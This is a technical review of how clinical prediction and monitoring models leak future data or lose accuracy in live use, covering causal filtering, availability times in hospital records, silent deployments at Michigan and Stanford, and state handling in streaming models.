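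Removing the look-ahead is not enough to make a method work on a continuous stream of data. The TEASER algorithm avoided the normalisation flaw because its developers were warned about it before publication. But when Wu, Der and Keogh placed examples from the GunPoint dataset between long stretches of random data, TEASER raised thousands of false positives for each true one. Random data differ from a patient's daily life, so this ratio is a poor guide to a clinical monitor's false-alarm rate. The result still shows that an algorithm can work without using future data and yet depend on being told where each pattern begins.

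Before publishing, they wrote to every author of a paper on early classification, and they answer several objections in an appendix. One objection is that not every problem needs normalisation. They reply that without it, small differences in level outweigh differences in shape, and that their criticism doesn't apply when the level itself matters, as with pressure in a boiler approaching its limit. This exempts much of patient monitoring, where an oxygen saturation of 80% is worrying whatever the average of the recording.

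The criticism does apply to classifying heartbeats by shape, since the level and size of the ECG can vary from beat to beat without medical meaning. But a monitor can wait for the complete beat and normalise it properly with very little delay. Wu, Der and Keogh calculate that one method, which needs 64% of a half-second heartbeat, would alert a doctor only 0.18 seconds sooner than waiting for all of it.

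### Thirty more seconds of data

A 2015 competition gives a rough idea of how much later data can improve a score. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, collected 1,250 alarms from bedside monitors in four hospitals. Each alarm warned of one of five life-threatening heart rhythms, and many were false. Competitors wrote programs to tell the true alarms from the false ones, with 750 alarms for training and 500 in a hidden test set. In the real-time event, a program received the five minutes before the alarm and nothing after it. In the retrospective event, it could also use up to 30 seconds of data from after the alarm. The score penalised suppressing a true alarm five times as heavily as letting a false one through:

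score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP are true alarms that the program kept, FN are true alarms it suppressed, TN are false alarms it suppressed, and FP are false alarms it kept.

The best real-time score was 81.39 and the best retrospective score was 85.04, but different teams achieved them. The retrospective winners were Fallet, Yazdani and Vesin, in *A Multimodal Approach to Reduce False Arrhythmia Alarms* (2015). A better comparison uses the nine leading entries for which Clifford, in *False alarm reduction in critical care* (2016), gives both scores:

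| Team | Nothing after the alarm | Up to 30 seconds after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesinger | 81.39 | 84.96 | +3.57 |
| Kalidas | 79.44 | 81.85 | +2.41 |
| Krasteva | 79.41 | 79.56 | +0.15 |
| Couto | 79.02 | 78.28 | −0.74 |
| Fallet | 76.11 | 85.04 | +8.93 |
| Hoog Antink | 75.55 | 75.18 | −0.37 |
| Eerikäinen | 75.54 | 75.52 | −0.02 |
| Ansari | 74.48 | 76.57 | +2.09 |
| Liu | 71.68 | 75.91 | +4.23 |

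Six of the nine scored higher in the retrospective event, and the median difference was 2.1 points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the real-time scores cover all 500 test alarms, while the retrospective scores cover only the 250 for which the organisers supplied later data.

The different alarms could explain a good part of the differences in score. Clifford's editorial says Liu's program used the 60 seconds before the alarm, yet its score rose by more than four points. If it ignored the later data, the entire rise came from the different alarms. Fallet and colleagues describe using later data only for asystole, when the heart stops beating, and only two or three seconds of it. About a fifth of the test alarms were for asystole. If the later data had corrected every mistake on those, the team's score on the full test set would have risen by roughly four points, not nine. The scores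 are also sensitive to single cases. With 250 alarms, suppressing one more true alarm would have lowered the winning program's score by about 1.7 points.

The organisers ran each program twice on the 250 longer recordings, once on the full recording and once on a version cut off at the alarm, so they could have compared the two directly. The editorial's score tables do not give the results for the cut versions separately.

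The experts who judged whether each alarm was true could also look ahead. They initially saw the signal from 15 seconds before the alarm to 5 seconds after it, and they could scroll further. This is a sensible way to establish the truth, but it may favour a program that sees the same later data.

Later work has closed most of the gap without using future data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, combined a neural network with the rules of the 2015 real-time winner and scored 84.47 on the full real-time test. Making better use of past data may therefore help about as much as waiting half a minute for new data. Clifford suggests that a 30-second delay might be acceptable if it makes alarms much more reliable, though he calls this debatable. However long the delay, a bedside monitor cannot use the mean of a whole recording,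 because the recording is still in progress.

### Causal filters and what they cost

In live use, a causal filter can replace forward-backward filtering. It computes each new output from the latest sample and a few stored values, then updates those values for the next sample. The program has to keep the stored values from one window to the next, because a filter that restarts with every window distorts the beginning of each one while it settles.

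The main drawback of causal filters is that they all delay the signal, as *A Scalable Real-Time Architecture for Neural Oscillation Detection and Phase-Specific Stimulation* (2020) states. This matters most for devices that must act at a certain point in a brain wave, such as by delivering a magnetic pulse at its peak. At 10 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so a 25-millisecond delay puts the pulse a quarter of a cycle late. *A Bayesian Optimized Biquad Filter-Burg Model for Real-Time EEG Phase Estimation* (2026) reports measurements from 20 people in each of two frequency bands. The error in locating the current point in the wave rose with the filter's delay, with a correlation of about 0.97 in both bands.

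A difference of 25 milliseconds would hardly affect a seizure detector that scores ten-second windows. In *Noise will be noise* (2021), a signal-processing study outside medicine, a causal filter detected a signal about as well as the non-causal filters it replaced. Causal filtering may therefore make detecting an event only slightly less accurate, but timing it much less so.

A model can also learn to make up for some of the delay. In *Estimation of phase in EEG rhythms for real-time applications*, McIntosh and Sajda (2019) used a non-causal filter to locate points in the EEG's alpha rhythm, then trained models to estimate the same points from earlier samples alone. In 14 people, the models made smaller errors than conventional causal filters. Using later data this way is legitimate because they only supply the correct answers for training and testing.

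The non-causal estimates were themselves imperfect. In simulated EEG, where the true position in the wave was known, every method did worse against the true position than against the non-causal estimate. McIntosh and Sajda also passed all their recordings through a non-causal 50 Hz filter at the start, which introduced a little look-ahead into the study. They think this step was probably unnecessary.

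### A filter changed after the test

Zannat (2026), in *Label-Efficient Bilateral Attention for Parkinson's Disease Screening from Wrist-Worn IMU Signals*, shows how making signal processing causal can still leave a gap in the evidence. The study used movement recordings from 469 people who wore a smartwatch on each wrist. For the main tests, Zannat filtered the recordings with filtfilt and cut them into four-second windows. The model distinguished windows from people with Parkinson's disease from those of healthy people with an AUROC of 0.963, and from those of people with similar disorders with an AUROC of 0.960.

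Zannat recognised that filtfilt cannot run on a stream and replaced it with a causal filter for the version on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. This version correctly filters each sample as it arrives and keeps the filter's memory between samples. The paper reports its speed, 124.5 milliseconds per window, but not its accuracy with the new filter, so the published accuracy was measured on a different program from the one on the device.

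The difference could matter because filtering had a large effect in this study. Without it, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points on the first task and 6.7 on the second. Replacing the filter should do less harm than removing it, since the new one is still meant to keep the useful frequencies. But filtfilt applies its filter twice without shifting the signal in time, so the model learned from signals with a somewhat different shape from those a live filter would produce. A filter that removes drift below 0.1 Hz also takes several seconds to settle, and each recorded task lasted only 10 to 20 seconds.

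The windows also differ between the main tests and the device. In the tests, they overlapped by 70% for healthy people and not at all for people with Parkinson's disease. The diagnosis isn't available to the device, so it uses a 50% overlap for everyone.

Zannat could check all this without new patients by running the stored recordings through the device's own filter and windowing, then scoring the model again. If accuracy fell, retraining on the causally filtered signals might recover much of the loss. Developers who use a causal filter from the start, as in *ERP-XTTN*, avoid the problem.

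### The truncation test

A developer can find most look-ahead without reading any code:

1. Run the complete program on a full recording and note its output for time t.
2. Delete everything after t and run the program again from the start.
3. Compare the two outputs for time t. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program used later data.

In the heart-rate example, cutting the recording after minute 4 changes the whole-recording value for that minute from −0.76 to +1.60. In the filter example, cutting just before the spike changes the output of forward-backward filtering from 1.33 to 0. The trailing window and the forward filter give the same output whether or not the recording is cut.

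The developer should repeat the test at many points in the recording, including the seconds just before real events. In a quiet stretch, the later data may resemble the earlier data so closely that the leak is too small to notice. If the program makes random choices, both runs need the same random seed.

The test can also measure how much of the later signal a program uses. The developer cuts the recording at t + 1 second, then t + 2 seconds and so on, until the output for time t stops changing. If it stops changing at t + 5 seconds, a live monitor can give the same output only after a five-second delay.

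A program can pass this test and still benefit from look-ahead introduced before the test began. Examples in the UCR archive were scaled using their full length, so cutting one leaves values whose scale still depends on the deleted part. The same problem arises if a developer hard-codes a mean computed from the whole recording or supplies the onset times of events. The test therefore has to start from the sensor's raw output and use nothing else from the recording. For hospital records, the cut has to be based on when each value reached the database, not when it was measured.

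## Hospital data that arrive late or change

Cutting off a hospital record at the moment of prediction removes look-ahead only if the record shows when each value arrived. Most stored records show when the measurement was supposedly taken, and the value may have reached the database hours later. Sensor dropouts and clock errors can also cause timing errors in waveform monitors, but hospital records add delays from people and paperwork.

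### Three times for one entry

- The event time is when the thing happened, such as when a nurse counted a patient's breaths or drew blood.
- The entry time is when someone typed the value in, or when a laboratory or device sent it.
- The availability time is when the model could first read it.

Suppose a nurse counts 28 breaths a minute at 08:00, which is fast. The ward is busy, so the nurse types the value in at 11:00 and backdates it to 08:00. The software that feeds the model picks it up at 11:15. The model runs at half past every hour, so it can't use the value until 11:30, but the patient goes to intensive care at 10:00.

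The stored record gives only one time for the fast breathing rate, 08:00. In an offline test, the model therefore has the rate from 08:00, raises an alarm at 08:30 and is credited with a warning 90 minutes before the patient's transfer at 10:00. On the ward, the model has only the previous evening's normal rate at 08:30 and 09:30. It first receives the fast rate at 11:30, 90 minutes after the patient has left. Cutting the stored record at 08:30 doesn't expose the error, because the fast rate is backdated to 08:00 and stays in the record.

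Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, describe software that converts hospital records for research and keeps the two times apart. For a prediction at time τ, it includes an entry only if

event time ≤ τ and availability time ≤ τ

The backdated breathing rate meets the first condition at 08:30 but not the second.

Late charting is ordinary hospital practice. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who does a task at 09:12 and records it at 11:31, while the software fills in the planned time of 08:00. They advise finding out what the times in a column mean if many of them fall exactly on the hour. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one nurse describes ticking off a whole morning's patient-education tasks at noon, and another describes giving extra insulin before the doctor has updated the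 order, "and yet the time on your records looks perfect".

A laboratory test involves an order, a blood draw, a preliminary result and a final result. A positive microbiology result often arrives more than a day after the nurse took the blood. Albu and colleagues recommend timing a model's inputs by when they became available, but timing the outcome it predicts by when it occurred. Kidney injury, for example, should be dated to when the nurse drew the blood that revealed it.

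### Values that change

Some values also change after they become available. Suppose the laboratory releases a dangerously high preliminary potassium result of 6.8 at 09:00 and corrects it to 4.2 at 10:00. A live model running at 09:30 would raise a false alarm. The stored record may contain only the 4.2, in which case an offline test would not show that alarm. Albu and colleagues note that laboratory values rarely change in this way, but that most record systems do not keep a full history of changes, and the stored time may be that of the last change.

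Diagnosis codes are a more serious case. Hospitals assign them mainly for billing, usually after the patient has left, and attach them to the whole admission without individual timestamps. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* reports that published models use these codes to predict outcomes of the same admission. One code records brain death, so a model that uses it to predict death in hospital already has the answer among its inputs. The documentation of MIMIC, a widely used public collection of hospital records, warns against using the codes this way.

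Yang and colleagues measured the effect of backdating diagnosis codes, using MIMIC records from 131,007 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. Their model used each patient's earlier history and information from the first six hours to predict whether the patient would die by the day after discharge. In the backdated version of the data, every diagnosis code from the stay carried the time of admission. The filtered version followed the two-part rule.

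| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 |
| Backdated | Filtered | 0.642 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 0.829 |

A developer who made the error throughout would publish a score of 0.965, but the model would score about 0.642 without the future codes. A model trained on filtered data scores 0.829, so the error also produces a worse model, because it learns to rely on codes that will be missing when it runs.

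Smaller timing errors did much less harm. A model trained on data filtered only by event time scored within 0.012 of the one trained with both conditions when the researchers tested the two models on filtered data. The effect may be unusually small for this task, because the model counts codes from the patient's whole history and predicts an outcome that is usually days away. Timing errors could do more harm to a monitor that depends on the latest breathing rate.

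*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the typical delays. Its benchmark, also built from MIMIC, tests how well language models name a patient's diagnoses at the moment of admission from the emergency department. Half of laboratory results became readable more than 1.2 hours after their event time, and half of radiology reports more than 1.8 hours after. The main benchmark filters by event time, so its inputs can include results that nobody could have read by admission.

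### The Michigan infection model

While Yang and colleagues reconstructed live conditions from stored data, Ötles and colleagues ran a model on live data at the University of Michigan's hospital and then compared its results with those from stored data on the same patients. The model estimates each adult inpatient's daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, using 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. The live run, in which staff did not see the scores, lasted from July 2020 to June 2021 and covered 26,864 stays, 188 of them with an infection.

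The training data came from a research warehouse, which receives records after two rounds of copying and processing, usually a day to a week late. That was too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second pipeline that delivered medications, vital signs and locations within eight hours, the length of a nursing shift.

After the live year, the team extracted the same patients' data again through the research pipeline to separate temporal shift from infrastructure shift.

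| | Stored 2019–20 | Stored 2020–21 | Live 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

For AUROC, the whole gap is the temporal shift plus the infrastructure shift:

0.011 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

Ranking patients was therefore slightly easier in the second year, but the live pipeline lowered performance by more than that gain. Without the re-extraction, a reader would probably have attributed the whole drop to the pandemic. But the gap was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056), and neither was the part due to infrastructure.

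Calibration, as measured by the Brier score, worsened by 0.023 between the two years of stored data but by only 0.003 between the pipelines. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems generous, because giving every patient the same risk of 0.7%, the actual infection rate, would have produced a better score of about 0.007. The model's predictions could rank patients by risk, but they were not reliable as probabilities.

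The flags also worsened more than the small change in AUROC would suggest. At a threshold fixed in advance, precision fell from 3.6% on the earlier stored data to 2.6% live, so the number of flagged patients for each infection rose from about 28 to 38.

### What differed between the two pipelines

The live pipeline failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a problem with the admissions data feed, and patients received no score on those days. For most patients, the two pipelines gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays, the two pipelines' highest scores differed by more than 0.5, and 41 of those stays included many days when the live pipeline was down. The infrastructure part of the gap therefore probably includes outages as well as wrong or missing values.

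About 77% of the inputs differed between the pipelines at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected the model's performance, the team took data from July to December 2020, when the live AUROC was 0.769. They replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the re-extracted values and evaluated the model again.

| Inputs replaced | New AUROC | Change |
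|---|---|---|
| Medications from previous stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications from the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Even data on medications from previous hospital stays can arrive late or change. The warehouse had not yet received data for the most recent days, so the live pipeline had to combine it with newer tables. The pipeline also used patient categories, which can change, to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital stays.

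Swapping in a re-extracted value can produce a gain even when the live value was correct, because the re-extracted value may contain hindsight, such as a medication's final end date when the doctor originally planned another. Ötles and colleagues found some differences that programmers can fix, such as the two pipelines translating the same location codes differently. But medication dates change as treatment changes, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result, so no live pipeline can supply those values early. The team therefore replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or change, with records of medications actually given.

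### Twelve models at Stanford

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) found larger drops with DEPLOYR, software that runs researchers' own models inside Stanford's hospital record system. When a clinician signs an order, DEPLOYR collects the patient's current data from the live database, converts them into the form used in training and runs the model. It saves the prediction and the inputs, and a separate program adds the outcome once it is known.

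Corbin and colleagues tested it with 12 models that predict, when a clinician orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. They trained the models on warehouse data from 2015 to 2021 and ran them silently for five weeks in early 2023.

| Test result predicted | Offline AUROC | Live AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
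| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |

All 12 scores fell, by a median of 0.05, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for six of them. The models share data and software, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate studies would be.

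The paper suggests three causes but does not separate their effects: changes in the data over time, values that appear in the warehouse to have been available earlier than they were, and imperfect translation between the two databases. The patients clearly changed, since the average age of those having a magnesium test rose from 53 to 62 and the share of abnormal sodium results rose from 12% to 17%. Extracting the data from the five live weeks again from the warehouse, as was done at Michigan, would have shown how much of the loss came from the pipeline.

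### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

A London study shows that late data can change which model looks best. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that estimate how many patients will need intensive care after planned surgery. CoreML uses 31 routine inputs, such as age, laboratory results and the planned length of the operation. FullML can also use the booking form and the assessment before surgery. The researchers compared both models with the hospital's record of which patients had an intensive care bed booked.

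These are the typical errors, in beds per day, at the largest of three sites for predictions made the day before surgery:

| Method | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| CoreML | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| FullML | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Booking record | 0.96 | 1.64 |

In live use, the ranking reversed completely. Booking and assessment data were 85–95% complete in the stored records but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff filled in much of the information later. Laboratory results were about equally complete in both. Testing on stored records had overstated the performance of the existing booking system even more than that of FullML, so anyone relying on an offline study would have concluded that neither model was worth having. CoreML also performed best in live use at one of the other two sites, while the booking system remained best at the third.

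The live test covered only 710 operations in three weeks, and the researchers could not calculate confidence intervals for the bed errors. The share of patients who went to intensive care also fell, from 16.5% in the offline test to 11.4% in the live test. The completeness figures are stronger evidence than the exact errors because they show directly which inputs were late. AUROC barely reflected the problem, falling from 0.91 to 0.88 for CoreML and from 0.92 to 0.88 for FullML.

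At least one model performed as well live as it had offline. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) used DEPLOYR to predict whether a genetic test for blood cancers would find a harmful mutation. The AUROC was 0.76 offline and 0.77 live, even though the distribution of the inputs shifted, an update to the record system renamed medications, and the laboratory added genes to the test during the study.

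The live confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate loss of performance remains possible. This model could plausibly maintain its performance in live use because its most important inputs include age, earlier blood diagnoses and blood counts, most of which are in the record well before a specialist orders the test.

Other recent live tests do not show how much of the drop in performance comes from late data. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes, in which the system looked for side effects of cancer treatment. It performed worse than it had offline, which the paper attributes to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. That explanation is a reasonable guess, but the data were not re-extracted to check it. Notes can also be incomplete when a model reads them. *Development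 and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* gives this as one reason for testing a sepsis warning system silently on hourly live data.

### Storing availability times

The simplest repair is to store the availability time next to the event time and apply the two-part rule in both training and testing. Yang and colleagues found that 71% of timed entries in a 100-patient sample of MIMIC became available after their event time. Two published conversions of the same sample into standard research formats had no separate field for availability time, so researchers working from either one could not apply the rule.

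Many hospitals never saved the availability time. Yang and colleagues had to assume that it equalled the event time for 11% of timed entries in the full MIMIC data, 51% of those from Johns Hopkins and nearly all of those from the University of Colorado. Their software marks these entries so that researchers can exclude them.

Albu and colleagues suggest a cautious substitute, moving an uncertain entry to the end of the period it belongs to. A nurse's observation would count as available at the end of the shift, and a diagnosis code at the end of the admission. In the opening example, a shift ending at 15:00 would make the 08:00 breathing rate available four hours later than it really was. This may understate the model's performance, but it is much less likely to inflate the results with information the model would not have in live use.

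### Training on snapshots of the live feed

Unlike an availability time, a snapshot preserves a value that somebody later overwrites, because it is a saved copy of exactly what the model received for one prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends taking a snapshot of the information visible at the time of the query. DEPLOYR saves its inputs with every prediction, so a hospital using it builds up a collection of snapshots. Ötles and colleagues want record systems to preserve the whole database as it stood at every moment, so that developers could also try inputs that the current model doesn't use.

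Snapshots take a long time to accumulate when the outcome is rare. The Michigan training data contained 1,589 infections, and the live year added 188. At that rate, the hospital would need more than eight years of snapshots to collect as many infections as the original training set. As a practical compromise, developers can train on stored data with availability times and keep the snapshots for testing and later adjustment. They can also drop inputs that usually arrive late, as the London comparison suggests.

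### Mapping checks

A model trained on warehouse data needs a mapping, a set of rules that matches each input to its source in the live system. Kim and colleagues had to match every medication, diagnosis and laboratory test this way. One wrong match can disable an input for every patient while the program keeps running.

Albu and colleagues recommend processing a whole admission at once, then processing it again piece by piece up to each prediction time, and checking that the results match. This works like the truncation test and catches programming errors such as a wrong time zone. It cannot catch a value with a false timestamp, since both runs would use the same timestamp.

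The Michigan comparison catches more. The team saves the live inputs, later extracts the same patient-days from the data warehouse, and compares the two sets input by input. If an input differs often, somebody has to find out whether the mapping is wrong or the record changed after the live input was saved.

Automatic checks can do part of this work. Yang and colleagues deliberately put 28 faults into their data, and their software's checks found all of them. Without the checks that compare different stages of the conversion, the software found only 13. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these results are weak evidence that the software would find faults they did not think of.

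Checks before launch cannot catch later changes to the record system, such as the new medication names at Stanford. DEPLOYR therefore tracks how often each input occurs over time. If a common drug suddenly appears to have no users, the most likely explanation is that its name has changed.

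## Keeping track of state in a continuous stream

A monitor's alarms depend on what it has stored from earlier, even if every value arrives on time. Tests on separate clips reveal little about this dependence, because the monitor starts each clip with an empty memory, gives one answer and stops.

A monitor has four kinds of state to keep track of:

| State | Examples | What a test on separate clips hides |
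|---|---|---|
| Filter and buffer memory | A filter's last outputs, the last five seconds of signal | How outputs just after a start or a gap differ from later ones |
| The model's hidden values | A recurrent network's summary of the earlier signal | Whether the model still works after running for hours |
| The alarm episode | Off, suspected, active, ended | How many alarms one event sets off |
| The patient's situation | Asleep, being moved, sensor off, just treated | How the monitor behaves in situations missing from the clips |

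### How models carry the past

A windowed network computes each score from only the latest window of signal, say ten seconds, and keeps no state between windows. It can't use older information, but errors caused by noise are also short-lived. With a ten-second window, a burst of noise stops affecting the scores ten seconds after it ends.

A recurrent network reads the signal in small steps and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden values, which it updates at every step:

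h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the new input, h_{t−1} holds the hidden values from the previous step, and f is a function the network learned in training. The network computes its score from h_t without rereading earlier samples, so it loses any information that the hidden values don't retain.

A state space model is a recurrent model with a simpler update:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

A_t sets how much of the old state the model keeps, and B_t sets how much of the new input it adds. This form lets a computer compute all the steps of a training clip in parallel. In live use, the model takes one step at a time, and each step takes the same amount of computation however long the model has been running.

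Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, and the input is a steady 1. Starting from 0, the state is 0.10 after one step, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after 22. The input never changed, but a classifier that uses the state could misclassify the start of monitoring as a change in the patient, which is known as the cold start problem.

### The same network on windows and on a stream

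Developers sometimes add memory to a windowed network to reduce computation. If an eight-second window moves two seconds at a time, three quarters of each window is signal the network has already processed. *Don't Think It Twice* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024) describes StreamiNNC, a method for convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal in several layers. StreamiNNC stores the intermediate results and processes only the new two seconds.

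The stored results don't quite match those of a full run. At the edge of a window the filters run out of signal, and the usual design fills the space with zeros. The network therefore computes a different result for the same moment depending on whether it falls at the edge of a window or in the middle. Kechris and colleagues can avoid this by using the real samples from before the window instead of zeros, but the network then needs retraining. They measured the effect on a network that estimates heart rate from a watch's pulse signal:

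| Version of the heart-rate network | Average error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|
| Original, full windows | 3.84 |
| Original, streaming | 4.42 |
| Original, streaming with misaligned pooling | 6.73 |
| Retrained, full windows | 3.36 |
| Retrained, streaming | 3.38 |

Pooling replaces each group of neighbouring values with a single value. If the window moves by a distance that isn't a whole number of groups, the new groups contain different samples from the old ones, so the stored results no longer match them.

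For two seizure detectors, one for EEG and one for wrist movement, the streaming outputs differed from the full-window outputs by 3.3–3.6% of the output range, compared with 5.8% for the original heart-rate network. The zeros affect every value in the last layer of the heart-rate network but only 1–3% of those in the detectors, because the detectors have shorter filters. A variant that saves memory by not storing the samples needed at the joins raised the difference to 20% for heart rate and 7% for EEG, but lowered it to 2% for wrist movement.

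A 3% change in the output would alter an alarm only if the score was already near the threshold. The paper compares outputs and doesn't count seizures or false alarms, so the effect on alarms is unknown. The heart-rate results show that a streaming version can be as accurate as the original, but that a developer can't assume this without testing it.

### Cold starts and long runs

*From Compression to Deployment* (2026) reports how long a cold start lasts in a small recurrent network that recognises activities such as walking and standing. Over 100 test windows of 2.56 seconds each, the network's label took a median of 1.48 seconds to settle, and 2.50 seconds in the worst case. In one window, the person was standing, but the network labelled the activity as walking and then climbing stairs before settling on standing. A test that scores only the final label would count that window as correct.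 A live program that cleared the network's hidden values at the start of every window would typically show an unsettled label more than half the time.

The paper concludes that a running device would take about the measured time to confirm a change of activity. The measurement doesn't establish this, because timing started at the beginning of a window, not at a change of activity. A network that still holds hidden values from a long walk might need more or less time to confirm the change.

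Models can also fail when they run for much longer than their training clips. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied this in language models, including Mamba-2, a state space model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Mamba-2's predictions can become much worse beyond that length, and by token 8,192 the spread of its hidden values had almost doubled. The researchers argue that such a model learns to work only with the hidden values that occur soon after it starts from zero, and that a long run produces values that never occurred in training.

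Their remedy, state passing, starts most training passages with the hidden values left over from a different passage. After 100 extra training steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget, the Mamba-2 models could handle 32,000 tokens. After 500 steps, the method worked up to 128,000 tokens. Starting from random noise did not work for the larger models, which suggests the starting values must be realistic.

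A developer could train a monitor in the same way, but the evidence comes from text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu assume that inputs late in a sequence resemble the earlier ones, which is less plausible for a patient who falls asleep, wakes up and receives treatment. One day of monitoring is also 17,280 times as long as a five-second training clip, whereas their longest test passages, at 256,000 tokens, were about 128 times the training length.

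Resetting the model at intervals would keep the hidden values within the range seen in training, but each reset causes another cold start.

### CaMBRAIN

*CaMBrain* (Durgam, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a state space model designed to follow EEG continuously. The model, CaMBRAIN, reads 62.5 milliseconds of signal at a time, updates its internal state and can produce a new score 16 times a second. The researchers first trained it on about 21,000 hours of EEG to predict hidden and upcoming parts of the signal, then adapted it to detect seizures, artefacts, abnormal EEG and mental stress.

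On five-second windows from CHB-MIT, a public collection of seizure recordings, CaMBRAIN had an AUROC of 0.921, and the best competing model, REVE, had 0.908. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation across CaMBRAIN's training runs, which was 0.017. The researchers also divided the data by recording, not by patient, so the same patient's recordings can appear in both the training and test sets.

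Another of their tests is more relevant to live monitoring. They ran the model through continuous recordings, either carrying the hidden values throughout or clearing them every five seconds:

| Measure | State carried | State cleared every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.889 | 0.874 |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) | 72.3% | 66.6% |
| Average seizure probability at onset | 25% | 12% |

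Carrying the state improved every measure, though the average probability at onset was still well below the 50% threshold used for balanced accuracy. Some of the gain may come from avoiding cold starts rather than remembering the distant past, because the comparison version had only a fraction of a second of signal just after each reset. A conventional monitor with overlapping windows always has the full five seconds. The paper also gives no false alarm rate.

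There is little evidence on long runs. Durgam and colleagues trained the model on five-second windows and showed that the size of its hidden values stayed stable over 45 seconds of one recording. They also confirmed that speed and memory use stayed constant for up to four hours, but this does not show whether accuracy did. Processing the signal step by step and processing it in parallel gave probabilities that differed by at most 0.0003, but each run covered only five seconds of input.

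The other large models need 6 to 158 times as much computing as CaMBRAIN if all of them produce 16 scores a second. A seizure monitor may not need that many. At one score a second, CBraMod, the least demanding of the other models, would need about 0.5 billion operations a second, less than CaMBRAIN's 1.23 billion.

The model uses no future data, but the published signal preparation does. For streaming, the researchers normalised the signal over the last five seconds instead of the whole window. They list a zero-phase filter as a step for all recordings and describe no replacement for it in streaming, so the streaming results apparently come from recordings that had already been filtered this way.

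In one example recording, the score began to rise about 15 seconds before the marked onset of the seizure. Leakage from the filter may have contributed, but it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the version with resets received the same filtered signal and stayed near zero until the onset. Repeating the test with a causal filter would show how much of the early rise remains.

The published reset procedure clears the hidden values and a counter that tracks the position in the signal. A live system would also have to clear the normalisation buffer, because otherwise the previous patient's signal would affect the scaling of the next patient's first five seconds.

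### A minute as a sequence or a snapshot

Remembering the order of a signal is useful only if the order carries information. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, tested this on 498 of the training alarms from the 2015 competition on false heart-rhythm alarms. Ramachandran's program converts the signal into images showing which frequencies are strong at each moment. One version reads a full minute as one image, while the other splits the minute into six ten-second images and feeds them in order to an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

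The paper's main comparison gives an AUROC of 0.822 for the sequence and 0.641 for the snapshot. A second comparison used the same settings for every version and found a much smaller difference:

| How the minute was divided | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One 60-second image | 0.778 |
| Two 30-second images | 0.756 |
| Three 20-second images | 0.798 |
| Six 10-second images | 0.811 |

With matched settings, the advantage of the sequence is 0.033 rather than 0.181, and splitting the minute in two did worse than leaving it whole. Even the smaller gain may not come from the order of the images. Each image has 64 by 64 points, so six images show the minute in six times as much detail along the time axis. Ramachandran acknowledges that the benefit could come from processing smaller pieces. Training and testing the model with the six images in random order would show how much the order matters.

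The paper uses the final 60 seconds of each recording and describes this as the signal available when the alarm sounds. But according to Clifford and colleagues, half of the competition's training recordings continue for 30 seconds after the alarm. Unless the program first cut those recordings at the alarm, half of the minute it used from each was recorded after the alarm sounded. The paper also treats the full five minutes as retrospective data, although a live monitor would already have the five minutes before an alarm.

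At a threshold of 0.5, the sequence model would have suppressed 65 of 158 true alarms, all of them for life-threatening rhythms. It would score about 50 under the competition's formula, compared with 81 for the real-time winner. However, the winner was scored on different alarms, and Ramachandran did not choose the threshold to suit that formula.
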